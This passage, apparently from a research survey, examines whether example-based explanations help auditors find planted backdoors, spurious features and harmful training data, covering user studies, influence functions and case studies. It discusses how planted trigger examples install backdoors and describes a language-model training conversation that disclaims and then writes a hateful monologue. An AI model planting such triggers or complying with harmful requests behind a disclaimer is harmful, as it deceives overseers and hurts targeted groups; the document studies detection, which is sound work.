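Here $q$ measures how similar the clean examples are to the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the ordinary features and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 planted examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

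The formula fits the general shape of the results, but it cannot explain why, in some experiments, enough planted examples worked without any clean data.

An auditor who trains a network on suspicious examples should therefore add clean examples of the same kind. The result also makes it less informative to train a new network on the reduced set and compare that network with the original. Condensation would probably drop most of the 9,000 clean digits as redundant. The backdoor affected 60.5% of the patched test images when the training data included those digits and 9.8% when it didn't, so a network trained on the reduced set could look much safer than the one under audit.

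## Studies with human reviewers

Reviewers can miss a fault even when a small set of examples contains clear evidence of it. Most of the experiments so far did not involve human reviewers; they measured what a set contained or trained new networks on it. Other researchers have shown examples to people and tested what they learned. Their measures of faithfulness depend on the reader, such as how often people correctly predict a classifier's answer after seeing its prototypes.

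### Deciding whether to deploy a faulty network

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find a spurious feature they haven't been told about. They deliberately trained faulty networks by giving the training images of one class a text tag (like a hospital's label on an X-ray), a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

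To check that a network relied on the added feature $s$, they took images that it had assigned to other classes, added the feature, and measured how often the answer changed to the altered class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr[f(x \text{ with } s) = j \mid f(x) \ne j]$$

They called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85, and sound if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three features.

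In the main study, 200 people judged networks that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. They rated how likely they were to recommend a network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One randomly chosen group received a warning about possible spurious signals, and the other did not. Some participants saw only the network's predictions, while others also saw one of three explanations:

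- Heatmaps mark the pixels that most affected a prediction.
- Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on an idea that the tester has defined with sample images, such as floppy ears.
- Influential training examples are the training images with the largest estimated effect on a prediction. The next section explains how researchers make these estimates.

The table gives the median ratings.

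| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty networks, and only when they had been warned. People who saw influential training examples gave sound and faulty networks the same median rating of 3, with or without the warning. Without the warning, the examples made people more cautious than predictions alone did.

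Computer measurements on hand X-rays help to explain this result. Suppose every training X-ray of children in one age group carries a hospital tag. If a reviewer looks up the most influential training examples for a tagged X-ray, most of them may also have tags. For an untagged X-ray, the examples look normal. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that to find a signal like the tag, the reviewer must already suspect it and choose a test input that contains it. If 1% of the test images had a tag, a reviewer who checked 20 at random would have only an 18% chance of seeing at least one.

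The ranking can also make a faulty network look reliable. One common check is whether the top-ranked training examples belong to the same class as the test image. Faulty networks did better on this check when the test image contained the spurious feature, because the feature linked the image to its class.

Heatmaps had other problems. On the X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with one that marked only the spurious feature, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The average scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the network was sound and did not use it, so a reviewer could wrongly reject that network. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which heatmaps helped people no more than the nearest training examples did.

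This is strong evidence against relying on influential examples to find an unknown fault, but much weaker evidence against reading a summary of the training data, because participants saw only examples ranked for single predictions. In the X-ray case, ten random training images from the altered age group would all have shown the tag, and a reviewer could have compared them with ten images from another group.

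### Prototypes with criticisms

A summary made only of typical examples may leave out the exceptions. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposed MMD-critic, a method that shows prototypes together with criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

The method uses a kernel $k(x, y)$, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for very different ones. With training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and prototypes $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the distance between the data and the prototypes is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

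$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j)$$

The first term does not depend on which prototypes the method picks. The second lowers the distance when prototypes resemble many training examples, and the third raises it when they resemble one another. A greedy algorithm adds one prototype at a time, choosing the example that lowers the distance the most.

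To choose criticisms, the method compares how common examples like $x$ are in the data with how common they are among the prototypes:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} k(x, z_j)$$

The prototypes under-represent examples like $x$ when $w(x)$ is positive and over-represent them when it is negative. The method picks criticisms where $w(x)$ is farthest from zero, with a bonus for criticisms that differ from one another.

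The mislabelled example on the line shows how this works. Class B has correct examples at 7, 8, 9 and 10 and the wrong one at 2.4. Let the kernel fall in a straight line from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 2. The examples at 8 and 9 are equally good first prototypes. If the algorithm takes 8, the squared distance is 0.52, and it then considers the other four:

| Example | Squared distance if added as second prototype | $w(x)$ after choosing 8 and 10 |
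|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.12 | (prototype) |
| 2.4 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The second prototype is 10, and the first criticism is the mislabelled example at 2.4. The ball-covering method from the benchmarks also left this example out of its prototypes, but a reviewer had to look for it in a separate list of uncovered examples. A criticism may be a wrong label or a rare genuine case, and the reviewer has to decide which.

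A reviewer who sees only prototypes may have to view many of them before seeing an exception. Suppose 5% of waterbirds are on land, and the kernel treats photographs with the same background as identical and all others as unrelated. One bird on land among $m$ prototypes is a share of $1/m$, which is closer to 5% than zero is only if $m$ is greater than 10. The first ten prototypes could therefore all show birds on water, and the eleventh would be the first on land.

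Kim, Khanna and Koyejo report that, in a pilot study, their prototypes and criticisms helped people understand and reason about data. A pilot is weak evidence of how much criticisms help, and understanding data is easier than finding an unknown fault in the data.

### Predicting a tree ensemble's answers

Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict a classifier's answers. Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020) did this in *Tree Space Prototypes*, using the kind of prototypes that A-PETE later built on. They extended the random-forest distance to boosted trees, which are added one after another to correct earlier errors. Their version gives more weight to trees that contribute more to the final prediction.

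They first checked how well different sets of prototypes could replace a forest. The table shows the results for telling handwritten 4s from 9s, a task on which the forest was 97% accurate.

| Selection method | Prototypes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen directly for accuracy | 18 | 97% |
| MMD-critic's prototypes | 65 | 96% |
| Chosen to be close to all examples | 163 | 97% |

The 18 prototypes were the quickest to read, but they lay mainly on the border between the two digits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance from an example to its nearest prototype was 0.61 with this set and 0.23 with the set of 163. The set of 18 would therefore show a reviewer how the forest separates similar digits but not what most of the digits look like.

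For the user study, Tan and colleagues recruited crowd workers and showed them descriptions of vehicles. A tree ensemble had classified each vehicle as fuel-efficient or not, and participants had to predict the ensemble's classification. One group saw prototypes. The other saw Shapley values, which divide a prediction into contributions from individual features such as engine size. Each person judged 13 vehicles, two of which were used to check attention and ability. After the researchers excluded people who failed either check, 42 participants remained.

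| Explanation | Correct predictions | Confidence (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 79% | 2.78 |
| Shapley values | 72% | 2.74 |

People predicted slightly better with the prototypes, by less than one vehicle in 13. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test ($p = 0.035$), but a two-sided test would give a $p$-value of about 0.07. The study had no group without an explanation, and people already know something about fuel efficiency, so it doesn't show how much either explanation added to that knowledge.

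One participant who saw prototypes worked out that the ensemble seemed to treat every vehicle with a small engine as efficient. Reviewers need to notice general rules like this one. But engine size is already a named feature, whereas a reviewer looking at photographs must first identify which feature matters.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether their distance could help someone correct wrong labels. They flipped a third of the labels on the 4s and 9s and ranked the images by how many of their ten nearest neighbours had a different label. Correcting labels in this order gave a more accurate forest than correcting them in order of training loss or at random, for the same number of images inspected. However, the reviewer was simulated and recognised every error, so the test measured only the ranking.

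### Networks that store image patches

Some neural networks include real training examples in the program itself. A part-prototype network classifies an image by comparing pieces of it with patches stored from training images. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, describe how ProtoPNet, the original version, works:

1. A network converts the image into a grid, with a list of numbers for each position.
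2. For each stored patch, the program finds the most similar position in the grid and records how similar it is.
3. A final layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up for each class.

With $f(x)_{a,b}$ for the list at position $(a,b)$ and $p_j$ for the stored patch, the similarity and the score for class $c$ are

$$g_j(x) = \max_{a,b}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(p_j, f(x)_{a,b}\big), \qquad \text{score}_c(x) = \sum_j w_{cj}\, g_j(x)$$

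Each prototype begins as a list of numbers that training adjusts freely. Training then replaces the list with the closest patch from a training image, so people can look at the prototype.

An invented example shows how a stored patch could reveal a spurious feature. Suppose a network has two patches for waterbirds, a webbed foot and waves, and two for landbirds, a beak and a claw. All the weights are 1. A photograph of a landbird over water has similarities of 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to these patches, in order. The waterbird score is 1.2 and the landbird score is 1.0, so the network misclassifies the bird. Without the patch of waves, the waterbird score would be 0.3 and the network would classify the bird correctly.

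A typical ProtoPNet for CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, stores ten patches per species. Reviewing all 2,000 would take 33 hours at a minute each.

### Judging predictions from patches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether such explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 50 participants. Two of the methods they tested, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, show stored patches. ProtoTree uses a decision tree that checks at each step whether a patch is present in the image. The other two, GradCAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps.

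In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and chose the correct one. The bird species were hard for non-experts to tell apart, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. The last column covers only images that the network classified correctly, and someone guessing at random would score 25%.

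| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. If a ProtoPNet were right on 80 of 100 images, a reviewer would, at these rates, accept about 59 of the correct predictions and 11 of the wrong ones. The accepted predictions would be 85% correct, only five points better than without the reviewer, and the other 30 images would remain undecided.

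Participants also rated how similar each patch looked to the part of the image that the network had matched with it. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's was close to zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlation was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, and neither differed significantly from zero. A reviewer who sees a matched patch may therefore have little idea what the network found similar about it, as in the example of the ducks and the pond.

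People still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a network without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. This suggests that showing examples can increase trust without helping people notice mistakes.

*HIVE*'s results may be partly due to its design. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the studies asked for detailed ratings of vague qualities, on which opinions differ widely. It also objects that the studies hid the network's similarity values and divided the patches by class, although many of these networks do not classify images that way. Kim, Meister and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in their pilot studies found the complete ones overwhelming. For ProtoTree, which has 511 decision points, participants made only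 the last two decisions themselves.

This objection is reasonable, but it does not show that a reviewer can read the full explanation. Participants also answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood how a tree works. Their difficulty was probably in judging the patches. Kim, Meister and colleagues acknowledge that each study was small and that an ideal evaluation would involve experts, such as people who know birds well, or the system's intended users.

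### Removing spurious patches

Finding a fault in a whole network differs from judging one prediction. A stored patch that shows only sky is suspicious even if the reviewer can't say which predictions it affects. Several researchers have therefore asked whether people could improve a part-prototype network by removing such patches.

In *But that's not why*, Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022) found that between 157 and 251 of the 2,000 patches in ProtoPNets trained on bird photographs did not overlap the bird. Removing these patches and retraining the final layer lowered accuracy only slightly, from 77.8% to 77.6%.

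They also tried replacing the patches by training the network further after each round of rejections, to push the rejected prototypes away from the background. The first round produced between 38 and 77 new background patches, none the same as before. It took five rounds to eliminate them all, and accuracy fell to 74.9%. A reviewer who corrects a network by retraining it therefore needs to check the patches again after retraining.

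The five rounds required about 350 clicks, but that count leaves out the time spent looking at patches. Viewing all 2,000 patches in each round, or 10,000 in total, would take over five hours at two seconds each. A program also simulated the user, rejecting patches according to outlines of the birds in the dataset, so the experiment shows how removing patches affects a network but not whether people would choose the right ones.

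Donnelly and colleagues tested removal with real people. Their tool, Proto-RSet, avoids retraining by computing a whole collection of good networks in advance. These networks share the same patches and differ only in the weights of the final layer. Let $\mathbf{w}^*$ be the best weights, $\ell$ the training loss and $\theta$ the highest loss that the developer will accept. Near the best weights, the loss is approximately quadratic, so the acceptable weights are those for which

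$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}^*)^{\top} H\, (\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}^*) \le \theta - \ell(\mathbf{w}^*)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. The acceptable weights form an ellipsoid. Removing patch $j$ means setting $w_j = 0$, which is possible if the plane $w_j = 0$ cuts through the ellipsoid. For a single patch, this happens when

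$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{jj}} \le \theta - \ell(\mathbf{w}^*)$$

The denominator is large when other patches can compensate for the removal of patch $j$. In one case, removing a patch roughly doubled the weight of another. If the plane does not intersect the ellipsoid, the program warns the user that removing the patch would make the network too inaccurate.

Donnelly and colleagues created a known fault by adding a coloured square to every training image of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They then trained a network with 1,509 patches and counted 27 that clearly showed only a square. They instructed participants to remove every patch that focused entirely on a coloured square, and 51 people completed the task.

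The researchers rejected 20 of the 51 submissions because the participants had found no more than two of the 27 patches or had removed more than two patches from images without squares. The results cover the other 31 participants, who removed an average of 81 patches each and took an average of 34 minutes to produce a corrected network. That is little more than a second per patch if they looked at all 1,509.

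| Method of removing the chosen patches | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 min | −0.5 points |
| ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network | 93.7 min | +0.8 points |
| Setting the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 points |
| Setting the weights to zero and retraining the final layer | 8.4 min | −0.6 points |

Proto-RSet was much faster than ProtoPDebug, which makes it practical for a person to remove a few patches, see the result and continue. ProtoPDebug's effect on accuracy also varied widely between users, and retraining can undo a reviewer's decisions. For one participant who had found all 27 patches, the network ProtoPDebug produced still had 21 patches that mainly showed squares, compared with seven for Proto-RSet.

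Quick reviewing can also be imprecise. People in the study removed about three times as many patches as the researchers considered clearly faulty. Almost all the extra patches must have come from images with squares, because the researchers excluded anyone who removed more than two patches from other images. Some probably showed part of a square, but others may have been legitimate. The small loss in accuracy suggests the extra removals did little harm.

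The accuracy figures come from images without squares. They show that the corrected networks still recognised birds, but not how the networks would respond to a bird beside another species' square.

More importantly, participants knew what the fault looked like. A person who knows that coloured squares are a problem can scan 1,509 patches in half an hour, but an auditor without that knowledge has to consider every background, object and texture the patches might share.

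Proto-RSet's warnings may help with that harder task. Donnelly and colleagues applied the tool to a network that classified skin lesions using 21 patches. They judged that ten patches either missed the lesion or duplicated another patch. They removed nine of these, leaving 12 patches, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tool warned against removing the tenth, which seemed to focus on something irrelevant. When they removed it anyway, along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

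A dermatologist should examine a patch like that one. It may show something medically useful that non-experts missed, or it may show that the network depends heavily on a spurious feature. There are only 21 patches, so an expert could study each in detail and compare it with the full photograph it came from.

### How the designs compare

These experiments gave people different tasks and different amounts of information.

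| Study | Task | Participants | Examples shown | Did they know the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Rate a network for deployment | 200 people, about half with experience of training models | Top-ranked images for single predictions | Only the warned group |
| Tan and colleagues | Predict an ensemble's answer | 42 crowd workers | Prototypes of two classes | No fault to find |
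| Kim, Meister and colleagues | Judge single predictions | 50 crowd workers per study | Patches matched to one image | No fault in the network to find |
| Gerstenberger and colleagues | Reject background patches | A simulated user | 2,000 patches per round | Yes |
| Donnelly and colleagues | Remove patches showing squares | 31 crowd workers | 1,509 patches | Yes |

People did best when they knew the fault and could see all the stored patches. Participants who had to find an unknown fault saw only a few examples related to single predictions. None of these five studies tested an auditor's situation, with a summary of the whole training set and no description of the fault, so their results do not show whether 500 well-chosen examples would be enough.

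The crowd workers also had different expertise from reviewers in a real audit. They can recognise a coloured square, but they would be unlikely to notice that a snake was the wrong species or that a mark on an X-ray had no medical meaning.

A direct test would be affordable. Researchers could plant a spurious feature in a training set and give each reviewer 500 images from it, without saying that anything was wrong. One group would see a random sample, another would see prototypes with criticisms, and a third would see the mixture of easy, hard and random examples suggested in the previous section. Reviewers would then describe any pattern that worried them. With 42 reviewers per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a method that reveals the fault to 30% of reviewers and one that reveals it to 60%.

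The three groups would cost about $2,100 at ten seconds per image and the $12 an hour that Kim, Meister and colleagues paid. To measure false alarms, the test would also need an equal number of reviewers reading images from a sound training set, which would double the cost. Without that measure, the number of faults found would mean little, because Adebayo's participants gave sound and faulty networks similar ratings after seeing influential examples.

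## Case studies: tracing trained networks back to their data

In most experiments so far, researchers knew the fault in advance and had often planted it. In the cases below, they found faults that nobody had planted, usually by starting from a trained model. In this section, faithfulness means how well an explanation of a model predicts what the model does when someone changes its training data or input.

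### Why a summary of the data may not be enough

Two classifiers can learn different things from the same kind of photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two that recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%. One relied on a copyright mark in the corner of some photographs, and the other mainly on the horse and rider. Prototypes chosen using only the horse photographs would be the same for both classifiers, so they could not show an auditor which one relied on the copyright mark.

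Some of a network's behaviour may also come from other data. The more reliable of the two classifiers was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped it recognise the animals themselves.

The frequency of a pattern also doesn't show how much it matters. In the experiments with planted patterns, a line added to 100 training images misled the network almost completely or hardly at all, depending on which images had it.

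Training-data attribution instead selects examples by their estimated effect on a particular trained model. Influence functions estimate this effect without retraining the model.

### The influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern classifiers in 2017. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, write the influence of training example $i$ on a test example as

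$$I_i = g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1} g_i$$

The formula has three terms:

- $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on training example $i$. It describes how strongly the example pulls on each weight, and it tends to be large when the model fits the example badly.
- $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place. Multiplying by its inverse turns the pull into an estimate of how far the weights would move.
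- $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the test example. It converts the movement of the weights into a change in that loss.

A positive influence means the training example helps with the test example. With $n$ training examples, removing example $i$ should raise the test loss by about $I_i/n$, or lower it if the influence is negative.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts the value $w$ for every input, with squared error as its loss. Training sets $w$ to the average of the training values. There are 100 of these, with an average of 2, and one of them is 12, a typing error for 1.2. The gradient for that value is $2(2-12) = -20$, and $H$ is 2. For a test input whose true value is 1, the loss is 1 and $g_{\text{test}}$ is $2(2-1) = 2$. The influence of the error is therefore

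$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-20) = -20$$

Removing the error should lower the test loss by $20/100$, from 1 to 0.8. Retraining without it gives $w \approx 1.90$ and a loss of 0.81, close to the estimate. A training value of 3 would have an influence of only −2.

The estimate is less reliable for a neural network because the derivation assumes that the loss is convex, like a bowl with one lowest point, and a network's loss is not. The Hessian of a network with a billion weights also has a billion rows and columns, so practical methods compress the gradients and approximate $H$. Researchers then need to test whether the results still predict anything.

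### Checking the estimates by retraining

The usual test compares the estimates with models trained on parts of the data:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. For each subset, predict the model's output on a test example by adding up the influence of the training examples in the subset.
3. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by measured output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

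With $S_j$ for the subsets, $f_{S_j}(x)$ for the measured outputs and $\rho$ for the rank correlation, the score for a test example $x$ is

$$\rho\Big(\Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} I_i\Big\}_j,\; \big\{f_{S_j}(x)\big\}_j\Big)$$

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, using 232,585 passages of text. Their method, LoRIF, builds on an earlier method, LoGRA. LoRIF stores a heavily compressed gradient for every training example and approximates $H$ by its most important directions. The similarity search in the table ranks training examples by how closely the network's internal representations of them match its representation of the test passage.

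| Method | Rank correlation | Time for 487 test passages |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |
| Gradients compared without $H$ | 0.06 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 4.8 minutes |
| EK-FAC, which recomputes the gradients | 0.39 | 20 hours |

A training example's similarity to a test input was almost unrelated to its effect on the model's response, so a reviewer who looks up the most similar examples may learn little about why the model responded as it did. Leaving out $H$ also ruined the estimates. But even a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the rankings, so a single influence score is weak evidence.

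Li and colleagues also removed 50 passages, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 and repeated the training with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in all. The correlation between LoRIF's estimates and the measured effects was 0.40.

A third test is closer to what a reviewer would do with a ranking. For each of ten test passages, the training passages that LoRIF ranked highest were deleted and the model was retrained. Deleting 128 passages raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.87 on average. Deleting 58,146, a quarter of the data, raised it by 13.1. The 128 passages, which one person could read in about two hours, thus had 7% of the effect of a set 450 times as large. The top of the ranking contains unusually important examples, but each list applies to only one test passage.

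### When the same outliers top every list

In the one-weight example, the typing error has the largest influence on every test input because $g_{\text{test}}$ multiplies all the influences by the same number. Networks with many weights have a milder form of this problem, and critics object that influence rankings for these networks repeat a few outliers instead of explaining individual predictions.

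Barshan and colleagues measured how often the same training images recur as influential examples. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to list the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The resulting 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different images. On average, the network gave these images' labels a probability of just 51%, which suggests that many were unusual or mislabelled.

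Their reply, RelatIF, divides an example's influence by the distance it moves the weights:

$$\text{relative influence} = \frac{I_i}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert}$$

Suppose an outlier moves the weights a distance of 10, mostly in directions that don't matter for the test image, and has an influence of 3. A typical example moves them a distance of 2, almost entirely in a direction that does matter, and has an influence of 1.8. The outlier ranks first by ordinary influence, but dividing each influence by the distance gives relative scores of 0.3 for the outlier and 0.9 for the typical example, so the typical example ranks higher.

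With RelatIF, the CIFAR-10 lists contained about 26,400 different images, and the network gave their labels an average probability of over 90%. To check that the new examples still mattered, Barshan and colleagues took 100 handwritten test digits, removed the top-ranked training image for each, and retrained a simple classifier each time. The images chosen by RelatIF had about four-fifths as much effect on the test digit as those chosen by ordinary influence, and about a tenth as much effect on the rest of the data.

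Ordinary influence and RelatIF selected different training examples to explain why a network that predicts the language of a surname classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. Ordinary influence returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Bakai", while RelatIF returned "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov".

Barshan and colleagues did not test whether people find these examples more helpful. Someone looking for faults in the data may prefer the outliers, since they are fewer and more likely to have wrong labels. At a minute each, the 4,869 images would take 81 hours to review, and RelatIF's 26,400 would take 440 hours. A reviewer with less time could start with the images that appear in the most lists.

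Either way, each list explains one prediction, and in the study by Adebayo and colleagues such lists did not help people tell faulty networks from sound ones. The next two cases instead group the explanations of many predictions.

### The horse classifier

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, including horses, boats and aeroplanes. The faulty classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined applied a linear rule to a summary of each photograph's edges and textures, rather than using a neural network. The summary covered both the whole photograph and fixed areas such as quarters. The fixed areas made it easy for the classifier to learn a mark that always appears in the same corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a mark because they came from the same website.

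The researchers first noticed the problem by reading heatmaps. Theirs divide the classifier's score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the whole, and for many horses the largest shares fell on the mark. Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, so they also developed a procedure called SpRAy:

1. Make a heatmap for every image of a class and shrink it to a grid of 20 by 20.
2. Link each heatmap to the few that resemble it most.
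3. Use the links to work out how many separate groups there are.
4. Show a person examples from each group.

The third step uses the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W$ has a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links for each heatmap. $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the procedure is to look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

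For the horse class, a person had four groups to review. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the copyright mark in the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. When the researchers clustered the photographs themselves in the same way, they got a single group arranged by scene and colour. The mark covers too few pixels to affect that arrangement, so a summary of the photographs would probably have missed it.

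To confirm the fault, the researchers removed the mark from a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. They then pasted the mark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the classifier labelled it a horse. Removing the mark from horse photographs barely changed the neural network's decision. These tests clearly show that the classifier used the mark. But the researchers did not retrain it on corrected photographs, so they did not show that cleaning the data would have fixed the fault.

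The neural network also had a fault, which the researchers missed when they examined its heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes. SpRAy revealed a small group of aeroplane pictures that the network recognised partly by their top and bottom edges. The network needs square images, so the software padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For a plane in a clear sky, this added plain blue strips. Filling the space with random noise instead lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", and adding sky-blue strips to pictures of other things tended to raise it. A reviewer could have looked at every original photograph without finding this fault, because the software added the strips afterwards.

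The copyright mark, by contrast, was clearly visible. A random sample of 25 horse photographs would contain about five marks, with a 99.6% chance of at least one. Yet researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the mark's connection to the horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that people looked at the horses, as anyone who knew the task would. Reviewers needed the heatmaps to direct their attention to the mark.

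### Prototypes of what a network does

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, applied a similar idea to networks trained on ImageNet. Their method, PCX, chooses prototypes by how the network reaches its predictions instead of by how the images look. It treats each neuron in a chosen layer as a concept, such as red colour or water, and works on one class at a time:

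1. For every training image of the class, calculate how much each concept contributed to the network's score for that class.
2. Fit a few bell-shaped clusters to these lists of contributions.
3. Take the centre of each cluster as a prototype, and illustrate it with the nearest training image.

A reviewer can then compare a new prediction with the closest prototype. For one picture of a flamingo, for example, the network relied more on water and less on red than it does for a typical flamingo.

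Dreyer and colleagues tested the prototypes by switching off the concepts ranked most important in the nearest prototype, which lowered the network's score for the class. They also computed prototypes from different subsets of the training data and found them very similar, with similarity scores of 91% to 96% on three networks. This compares well with the unstable selections in the benchmarks, but the scores compare cluster centres, so two auditors might still see different photographs.

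The prototypes exposed several faults in ImageNet. Some represented objects that did not belong to the class, such as tigers under "tiger cat" and buses under "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage. Noise filters tend to miss consistent mistakes like these, but PCX can reveal them because the mislabeled images form a cluster and get their own prototype.

Other prototypes revealed spurious features. The most characteristic concept for "carton" was a pale Chinese watermark across the whole picture. A separate cluster of carton photographs had cats sitting in the boxes, and the network used the cats as evidence for the label "carton". Low-resolution photographs were so common under "Windsor tie" that the network associated blur with ties and labelled a blurred picture from an unrelated dataset as a tie.

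At a minute each, reviewing one prototype for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 17 hours, and reviewing eight per class would take 133 hours. A minute may be too short, since each prototype comes with several concepts to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues do not say in the main text how many prototypes they inspected. The misclassified picture supports their finding about blur, but they did not confirm the faults they found by correcting the labels or removing the watermarked photographs and retraining.

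### A harmful example in a language model's data

Li and colleagues used attribution to look for harmful data in the training set of OLMo-3-7B, which is a language model rather than a classifier. The case concerns a single training example.

The data were conversations used to fine-tune the model. The researchers searched for conversations that both LoRIF and LoGRA ranked first for many different queries but that similarity search did not retrieve. In one, a user asks for a monologue attacking LGBTQ+ people, framed as fiction set in a distant future. The response contains reasoning about whether this is safe, followed by a disclaimer and the monologue.

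The queries that led to this conversation were very different from it, including one about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and another about a legal case on negligence. Similarity search returned conversations on those topics, but further training on them had much less effect on the model's answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying.

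A person can read one conversation in a few minutes, and this one clearly deserved attention. The explanation is less certain. LoRIF uses the same kind of compressed gradients as LoGRA, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. An example that ranks first for many unrelated queries may also be the kind of outlier that RelatIF was designed to rank lower. Li and colleagues propose replacing the response with a refusal and testing the model again, which would help settle the question, but they did not do this.

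The researchers also selected this case from examples that similarity search had missed, so it can't show how often attribution does better. Their broader comparison used 1,000 queries and measured whether one more training step on the top-ranked conversations made the model's response more probable. LoRIF scored 0.99%, LoGRA 0.55% and similarity search 0.14%. However, another language model rated 18% of LoRIF's top-ranked conversations completely irrelevant to the queries. A reviewer would struggle to tell whether such a conversation had a real but obscure effect or was ranked highly by mistake.

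### The labels of Tiny Images

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, found serious faults in Tiny Images without examining a trained model. The collection held 79 million small photographs in about 76,000 categories and was the source of the widely used CIFAR datasets. Its creators had taken the category names from WordNet, a database of English words that includes slurs and other insults.

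Prabhu and Birhane found racist slurs among the dataset's category names, with photographs of people filed under them. The curators withdrew the dataset after news outlets reported on a draft of the paper. The labels were offensive regardless of what a network had learned from them, so nobody needed to retrain one to confirm the fault. For the same reason, the audit does not show how any particular classifier behaved.

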